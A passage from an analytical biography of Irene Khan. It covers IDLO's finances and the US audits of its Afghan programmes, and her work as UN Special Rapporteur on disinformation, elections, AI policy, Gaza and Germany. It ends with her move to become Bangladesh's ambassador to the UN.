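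The accounts support this. IDLO's *Balance Sheets* for 2012 and 2013 show only €625,079 in unrestricted cash at the end of Khan's first year, less than two months of staff costs. The table compares those years with the audited figures in IDLO's *Financial Statements and notes for the year ended 31 December 2019* (2020). The 2012 membership figure comes from Khan.

| Measure | Early in her term | 2019 |
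|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €17.1 million (2012) | €47.1 million |
| Members | 26 (2012) | 37 |
| Country offices | 7 (2013) | 17 |
| Countries with programmes | more than 45 (2013) | more than 40 |
| US government grants | €7.3 million (2012) | €21.4 million |
| Unrestricted grants | €2.8 million (2012) | €7.0 million |

Revenue almost tripled, but not steadily. IDLO's *Financial Statements 2016* shows a fall from €36.5 million in 2015 to €30.5 million in 2016. Khan said IDLO had changed from a small training institute in Rome into a global organisation. That slightly overstates the change during her term, because IDLO was already running programmes in more than 45 countries by 2013. The growth was in the size of the programmes and the number of permanent offices.

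IDLO still depended heavily on a few governments. The United States provided about 43 per cent of its revenue in 2012 and 45 per cent in 2019. Only about 15 per cent of its 2019 revenue was unrestricted, and more than half of that came from Italy. Khan named the narrow donor base and the shortage of unrestricted funds as weaknesses in her final report.

### Women's justice and Goal 16

Khan's strategy at IDLO adopted much of the argument of her book, which has a chapter on "legal empowerment". According to IDLO's *Annual Report 2019*, the plan for 2017–2020 had two main aims: to enable people to claim their rights, and to make laws and institutions fair enough for claiming them to be worthwhile. In practice, more of the effort went into institutions. Building them accounted for almost half of the programmes planned for 2020, a larger share than legal empowerment.

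Khan told the members she was especially proud of the work on justice for women and girls. Under her, IDLO adopted its first gender strategy and helped the governments of Kenya, Tunisia and Honduras reform discriminatory laws. It also worked on women's land rights in Burundi and on legal obstacles to women's businesses in Jordan. She said an evaluation of the gender strategy had found a real change in IDLO's culture.

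In Afghanistan, IDLO brought prosecutors, police, doctors, defence lawyers and shelter workers together every month to review cases of violence against women. An official in Nangarhar province said that cases used to take months to reach the right office, by which time the victim's injuries had healed and the physical evidence was gone, but that officials now referred them immediately. Such a programme could plausibly work this way, but the evidence is testimony from participants, which IDLO selected for its own annual report.

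At the UN, Khan campaigned for the rule of law to have a place in development policy. In 2012 she went to New York before a high-level meeting on the subject and, IDLO reported, met the head of UN Women and the ambassadors steering the negotiations. The Millennium Development Goals had contained no goal on justice, but their 2015 successors, the Sustainable Development Goals, included Goal 16, which covers peace, access to justice and strong institutions. In May 2019 IDLO organised a conference in Rome with the UN and the Italian government on progress towards Goal 16.

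IDLO calls itself a leading advocate for Goal 16, and Italy's offer to support a second conference suggests that at least one important donor valued the work. But many governments and organisations had pressed for such a goal, and it is impossible to say how much difference Khan made.

### What the American auditors found

The hardest outside scrutiny of her term concerned Afghanistan. In December 2012 the State Department wrote to Khan offering IDLO $47.8 million over thirty months to train Afghan judges, prosecutors and lawyers. The project was the largest in IDLO's history and was worth far more than its annual budget.

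In July 2013 the inspector general, John Sopko, warned the Secretary of State that IDLO seemed "ill-prepared to manage and account for" the money. In the letter, SIGAR (2013), he blamed the State Department for leaving out its usual clause on the right to inspect a recipient's records. He also accused IDLO of refusing to hand over complete copies of its training materials and some information about its budget.

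IDLO denied nearly all of this. In its response, *SIGAR's letter to Secretary John Kerry*, it said that the State Department could ask for an independent audit at any time, that IDLO's own audits had always been clean, and that it had already trained 700 people in 16 provinces. A State Department spokesperson, quoted by IDLO, also defended the award, pointing to a 50-page addendum with a detailed budget and monitoring plan.

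IDLO's revenue rose from €13.3 million in 2011 to €25.4 million in 2013, contrary to a claim SIGAR had passed on that its budget was shrinking. SIGAR had the better case on oversight, because being able to request an outside audit is weaker than having a right to inspect the books. In 2014 SIGAR recommended renegotiating the agreement to add that right, and the State Department agreed only in part.

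A second audit covered two later grants for access to justice in Afghanistan, which included work on violence against women. The accounting firm Conrad examined $33.5 million in costs from September 2014 to February 2020, almost all of it from Khan's time at IDLO. SIGAR's *Department of State's Supporting Access to Justice in Afghanistan Programs* (2021) reports that the auditors questioned $2.3 million, or about 7 per cent, nearly all of it because it was spent without adequate documents or approval. They found no evidence of fraud.

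The auditors' more serious doubt was about staff costs. IDLO had charged these according to its budget, without records of the time people actually worked on the programmes, and the auditors could not confirm that any of the $15.1 million was accurate. IDLO disputed all five findings but, according to the auditors, supplied no new documents. IDLO's 2019 accounts had received a clean audit opinion, but that opinion covered the organisation's finances as a whole, while the American auditors were checking whether particular costs belonged to particular grants.

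Neither American audit measured whether Afghan women got more justice. SIGAR sent the second to the State Department on 11 August 2021. The Taliban took Kabul four days later and soon abolished the women's affairs ministry, one of the institutions whose staff had worked with IDLO.

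## What did she do as UN Special Rapporteur, and what did she take on next?

Seven months after leaving IDLO, Khan took a job that again involved criticising governments. The Human Rights Council appointed her Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression on 17 July 2020, according to a UN press release carried by Scoop (2021), a New Zealand news site. She succeeded David Kaye, an American law professor, and was the first woman to hold the post.

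### A post with no power to compel

The UN Commission on Human Rights, which the Council later replaced, created the mandate in 1993. Its holder monitors the right to hold opinions and to seek, receive and share information, which Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The treaty bars governments from interfering with the right to hold opinions. A government may restrict expression, but the restriction must be lawful, meaning that a law makes clear what people may not say. It must also be necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals, and it must be proportionate, so a government can't ban expression where a milder restriction would be enough. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* notes that Khan was still arguing for this test in her last report.

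A rapporteur can write to a government about a journalist it has jailed or a bill it is drafting, and the UN later publishes the letter with any reply. She can visit a country if its government agrees. She also reports every year to the Council and the General Assembly. Governments do not have to follow her recommendations or answer her letters, and she does not speak for the UN. Her work has an effect mainly when judges, lawyers or campaigners use it.

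Besides the reports discussed below, Khan wrote on gender justice, media freedom, disinformation in war, sustainable development, disinformation aimed at women, and journalists in exile. She also reported on visits to Hungary, Serbia and Kosovo, and the Philippines.

### Disinformation and elections

In her first report, *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (2021), Khan concluded that governments and companies had mostly responded badly to disinformation.

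One difficulty is that disinformation has no agreed definition, as the Geneva Graduate Institute pointed out when it announced the report. Khan used the word for false information that people spread knowingly to cause serious social harm, and "misinformation" for false information that people spread without knowing it is false. Another difficulty is that Article 19 protects statements whether or not they are true, so a government can't ban a claim merely for being false. It has to show that the ban protects one of the interests in the treaty. Vague laws against "false news" don't require this and let officials decide which claims are true, often claims about themselves.

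Internet shutdowns are worse because they block corrections as well as false claims. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Criticizes Measures by Countries to Check Disinformation* reports that Khan said such measures add to misperceptions and entrench public mistrust. People who distrust official sources turn to rumour, so censorship can make disinformation worse. This is why she described free expression as both "the objective and means" of fighting disinformation, as quoted in Power Law Africa's *UN Special Rapporteur presents new report on disinformation*.

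In *To tackle disinformation, we must uphold freedom of opinion and expression* (2021), an article for the OECD, Khan credited social media with helping journalists expose corruption and marginalised groups build solidarity. But she wanted companies to review the business model that rewards them for holding people's attention. She asked governments to support independent media, teach people to judge what they read online, and rebuild public trust.

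This is a good argument against censorship but less convincing as a plan. Independent newspapers take years to build, and a false rumour about a vaccine can do harm in a week. Many of the people who pass such rumours on believe them, so they also fall outside Khan's definition of disinformation.

Her 2025 report on elections followed a run of votes worldwide between 2023 and 2025. Khan held workshops for the report in Addis Ababa, Bangkok, Santiago and Istanbul, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, a research programme at Columbia University. She discussed the report at a press conference alongside Gina Romero, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and association. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published the transcript as *Elections in the digital age* (2025).

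Khan argues that the right to vote depends on free expression, because voters need information and the freedom to argue about it. She said that politicians polarise the public, social media spreads disinformation and hate speech, and the news media are "too weak to debunk the lies", and that these failures make each other worse. She acknowledged in ReliefWeb's *Reverse the decline of freedom of expression*, a UN press release, that lying in elections is nothing new. Her description is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often disinformation changes a result, which is very hard to measure.

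### AI and the final report

AI became a separate subject in Khan's work in 2025. That May, she met in Brussels with her counterparts from Europe, the Americas and Africa. In their joint statement, posted on the website of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 2025), they complained that developers worked mainly within "technical ethics and market effectiveness" and gave too little weight to human rights.

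On 24 October 2025 the four issued a joint declaration on AI and freedom of expression, which contains seven principles. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Joint UN, OSCE, OAS, ACHPR Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression* quotes one of them, that freedom of expression "must be embedded throughout the lifecycle of AI", from design and training to deployment. Before releasing a system, a developer would therefore have to ask whose speech it might suppress. The principle alone doesn't specify what the developer should do when the answer is unclear.

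Khan presented her final report, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers*, on 17 June 2026. "AI has run amok," she told the Council, according to a summary of the debate by GICJ, a Geneva human rights group. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, the fullest account of the report, Khan argued that state and corporate power were converging, and that a few "tech oligarchs" now had more influence over the flow of information than newspaper owners ever had. Some of their companies had relaxed content moderation and cut independent fact-checking without properly examining the consequences for human rights.

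She was concerned that AI search summaries answer people's questions without sending them to the news sites that published the reporting, so those sites lose readers and advertising. She also warned that companies are hard to hold to account when they both generate content and control the platform carrying it. Her concerns about children were that chatbots can form manipulative relationships with them and that other tools can produce sexualised images of them.

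She asked for:

- independent regulators, free of political influence
- human rights due diligence by companies, meaning that they look for likely harms and deal with them
- more openness about how algorithms select and remove content
- stronger data protection
- data portability and interoperability, so that people can leave a dominant platform without losing their data or contacts
- competition policy that breaks the dependence on a few large companies

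At her June press conference, transcribed in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, Khan supported the last of these by saying that one digital company had more revenue than the GDP of 130 countries. The comparison exaggerates, because revenue includes the cost of supplies and GDP does not. Her other figure, a platform with three billion monthly users, is better evidence of the reach that worried her.

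Khan told reporters that some companies had become too powerful for most states to control. She also said that international human rights law had no gaps and that governments lacked only the will to act together. These claims are hard to reconcile, because human rights treaties bind states, which are supposed to control the companies. If most states cannot do so, the system has at least one gap. She proposed a coalition of smaller and medium-sized countries, with civil society and experts.

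She also accused the United States of using tariffs and sanctions to stop other countries from regulating American platforms and AI companies. She said this turned free expression into "fodder for geopolitics", according to a news agency report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* (2026). The Trump administration says such regulation censors Americans and discriminates against American companies.

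Other governments welcomed the report's criticisms when they applied to someone else. The European Union cited its own digital laws as examples of good practice. Russia condemned the convergence of states and digital corporations "in certain countries", in GICJ's paraphrase. China said that Khan had relied on misinformation about its policies, including the national security law in Hong Kong, and India complained of persistent bias. Khan told reporters that nearly all the governments had agreed with her, and asked what they would do about it.

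Khan disagreed more sharply with governments about children's access to social media. Australia had barred under-16s from it, and Britain had announced a similar ban. Khan and her regional counterparts issued a joint declaration on children's expression on 2 June 2026, and she told reporters that a blanket ban would cut teenagers off from their main source of information. She wanted governments to make companies build safer products instead. She supported her claim that bans don't work with little more than common experience of teenagers. Her objection about information is stronger, but her alternative requires governments to control companies that she considered almost impossible to regulate.

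### Gaza

Khan's 2024 report to the General Assembly was about the war in Gaza. UNB's *UN expert Irene Khan sees "global crisis" of freedom of expression* lists her main subjects as the killing of journalists, the suppression of protests around the world, the silencing of advocates for Palestinian rights, and a surge in disinformation and hate speech. She said that no recent conflict had threatened free expression so far beyond its borders. UN News' *Freedom of expression also under fire in Gaza war, rights expert says* (2024) reports that she blamed states and private actors for "unlawful, discriminatory and disproportionate" restrictions.

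Khan's superlative about Gaza is open to challenge, as her gulag comparison was in 2005. Russia jailed people for criticising its invasion of Ukraine, and the European Union banned Russian state broadcasters. But she could reasonably argue that Gaza was unusual because so many democracies restricted protest about a war they were not fighting.

Israel denies that it targets journalists and has said that some of those it killed were members of Hamas. In July 2025 Khan warned that the Israeli army's accusations were endangering Anas al-Sharif, an Al Jazeera reporter in Gaza. An Israeli strike killed him on 10 August. The army said he had led a Hamas cell, which Al Jazeera denied.

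Khan addressed this kind of dispute in guidelines on protecting journalists in armed conflict, which she submitted to the Council with her final report. Journalists are civilians and lose civilian protection only if they take a direct part in the fighting. She told reporters that they do not lose it merely because "the government that has killed a journalist says so". She named no state in the guidelines because she wanted every army to be able to use them.

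The principle is sound, but somebody still has to establish the facts in each case. Khan went too far when she said there had been no investigation of any killing in Gaza or the West Bank, going back decades. In 2022 the Israeli army examined the death of Shireen Abu Akleh, another Al Jazeera journalist, and concluded that one of its soldiers had probably shot her by accident, though it opened no criminal investigation. Impunity is certainly common. Austria told the Council in June 2026 that about 85 per cent of the killings of journalists covering wars since 2022 remained unresolved.

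### Germany

Khan visited Germany from 26 January to 6 February 2026, the first official visit there by any holder of her post. When it ended, she said hate speech against Muslims, migrants and women was rising, according to TRT World's *UN expert warns of surging anti-Muslim hatred in Germany*. She thought the government took the problem seriously but relied too much on criminal law and the security services.

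In her June report, she called for the repeal of section 188 of the criminal code, which sets heavier penalties for insulting or defaming politicians. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *UN Report on Freedom of Expression in Germany*, she argued that elected officials' reputations should get no more protection than anyone else's. She also objected to the domestic intelligence service labelling groups "extremist" without a clear legal definition. Freemuse's *UN Special Rapporteur Raises Concerns Over Artistic Freedom in Germany* describes her concern about cancelled cultural events and withdrawn invitations.

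The most disputed issue was the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free". When Germany banned Hamas in November 2023, the interior ministry listed the slogan as one of the group's symbols. On the first part of the Article 19 test, German courts have disagreed, sometimes within the same court, about whether the slogan is a crime, so a demonstrator can't be sure what the law forbids. On necessity, protecting Jews from hatred is a legitimate aim, but Khan thought the concept of "Israel-related antisemitism" in practice suppressed criticism of Israel and did not make Jews safer. The ban is weakest on proportionality, because it covers everyone who says the words, whatever they mean by them, when prosecutors could go after those who use them to incite violence. Khan concluded that a general ban on "the mere utterance of a slogan" was disproportionate.

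She recorded more than 2,100 charges for propaganda offences linked to Palestine activism in Berlin between October 2023 and January 2026, including 994 for incitement to hatred. These figures come from *The Limits of Human Rights Credibility*, an article by ELSC, a legal group that defends Palestinian activists and met Khan during her visit. She suspected excessive prosecution because many cases seemed to collapse, but her evidence for that was anecdotal. Without a dismissal rate, the number of charges can't show whether prosecutors overreached.

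The German government had already rejected similar criticism from Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, who objected in April 2026 to its restrictions on pro-Palestinian protests. According to ELSC, the government expressed "its disagreement with allegations of unlawful acts by the German authorities" and presented its measures as protection for Jewish life. ELSC says Germany has since widened its list of suspicious Palestinian symbols.

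Khan drew support from groups that agree on little else. The Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, called her sources balanced. In July the far-right AfD put ten questions to the government in *Kritik der UN-Sonderberichterstatterin für Meinungsfreiheit an der Einschränkung der Meinungsfreiheit* (Gläser, Frömming and colleagues, 2026), quoting her remark in a newspaper interview that banning political parties to save democracy undermines it. The AfD had an obvious interest, since its opponents were debating whether to seek a ban on the party.

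### From rapporteur to ambassador

Khan also called on Bangladesh, her own country, to repeal its Digital Security Act. The 2018 law set long prison terms for loosely defined online offences, and the police often used it against journalists and government critics. The writer Mushtaq Ahmed died in custody in February 2021 after nine months in detention under the Act.

Sheikh Hasina's government replaced the Digital Security Act in September 2023 with a Cyber Security Act that reduced some penalties but kept most of the offences. Mass protests drove Hasina from power in August 2024. The interim government repealed the Cyber Security Act in May 2025, and its new ordinance dropped nine of the old sections. The change of government probably did more to remove what remained of the Digital Security Act than any of the many people who had campaigned against it.

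On 8 July 2026 Bangladesh named Khan its permanent representative to the United Nations. According to the Daily Observer's *Bangladesh appoints Irene Khan as permanent representative to the UN* (2026), she would rank as a state minister, one level below a full minister, once she took office. She was still Special Rapporteur, and the Council session at which she had presented her last reports was due to end in two days.

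The Council's rules exclude people in "decision-making positions in Government" from such posts if there may be a conflict of interest. Khan seems to have followed the letter of the rules, because her term ended on 31 July and she presented her credentials to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, on 28 August. But for about three weeks she was responsible for judging every government's record on free speech while Bangladesh's government had publicly promised her a senior job. It would have been awkward for her to write to that government about a jailed journalist. An earlier resignation or a later announcement would have avoided the problem.

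The Council had begun looking for her successor in February. Amnesty International and other groups urged the Council to consider only "highly qualified and independent candidates" in a checklist carried by humanrightsdefenders.blog (*Checklist with criteria for candidates Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression*, 2026). Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez succeeded Khan.

As ambassador, Khan has continued to speak on some of her earlier subjects. On 28 September, at a UN event marking 25 years since the Durban declaration against racism, she called for human rights, equality and non-discrimination in the development of AI. The Bangladesh Today's *Human rights, equality must be ensured in AI development* (2026) quotes her as saying that Bangladesh was committed to upholding everyone's dignity "both online and offline". Her remarks were much more general than those she had made to the Council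 in June.

A month later she spoke at a dialogue on human rights and economics that Bangladesh organised with Morocco, South Africa and Uruguay. According to the bdnews24.com report *Human rights must be at the centre of economic policymaking* (2026), she said growth alone is not the real measure of economic progress, much as she had argued in *The Unheard Truth*. She called for fair taxation, affordable development finance and sustainable debt management. Bangladesh borrows heavily for development and would itself benefit from the last two.
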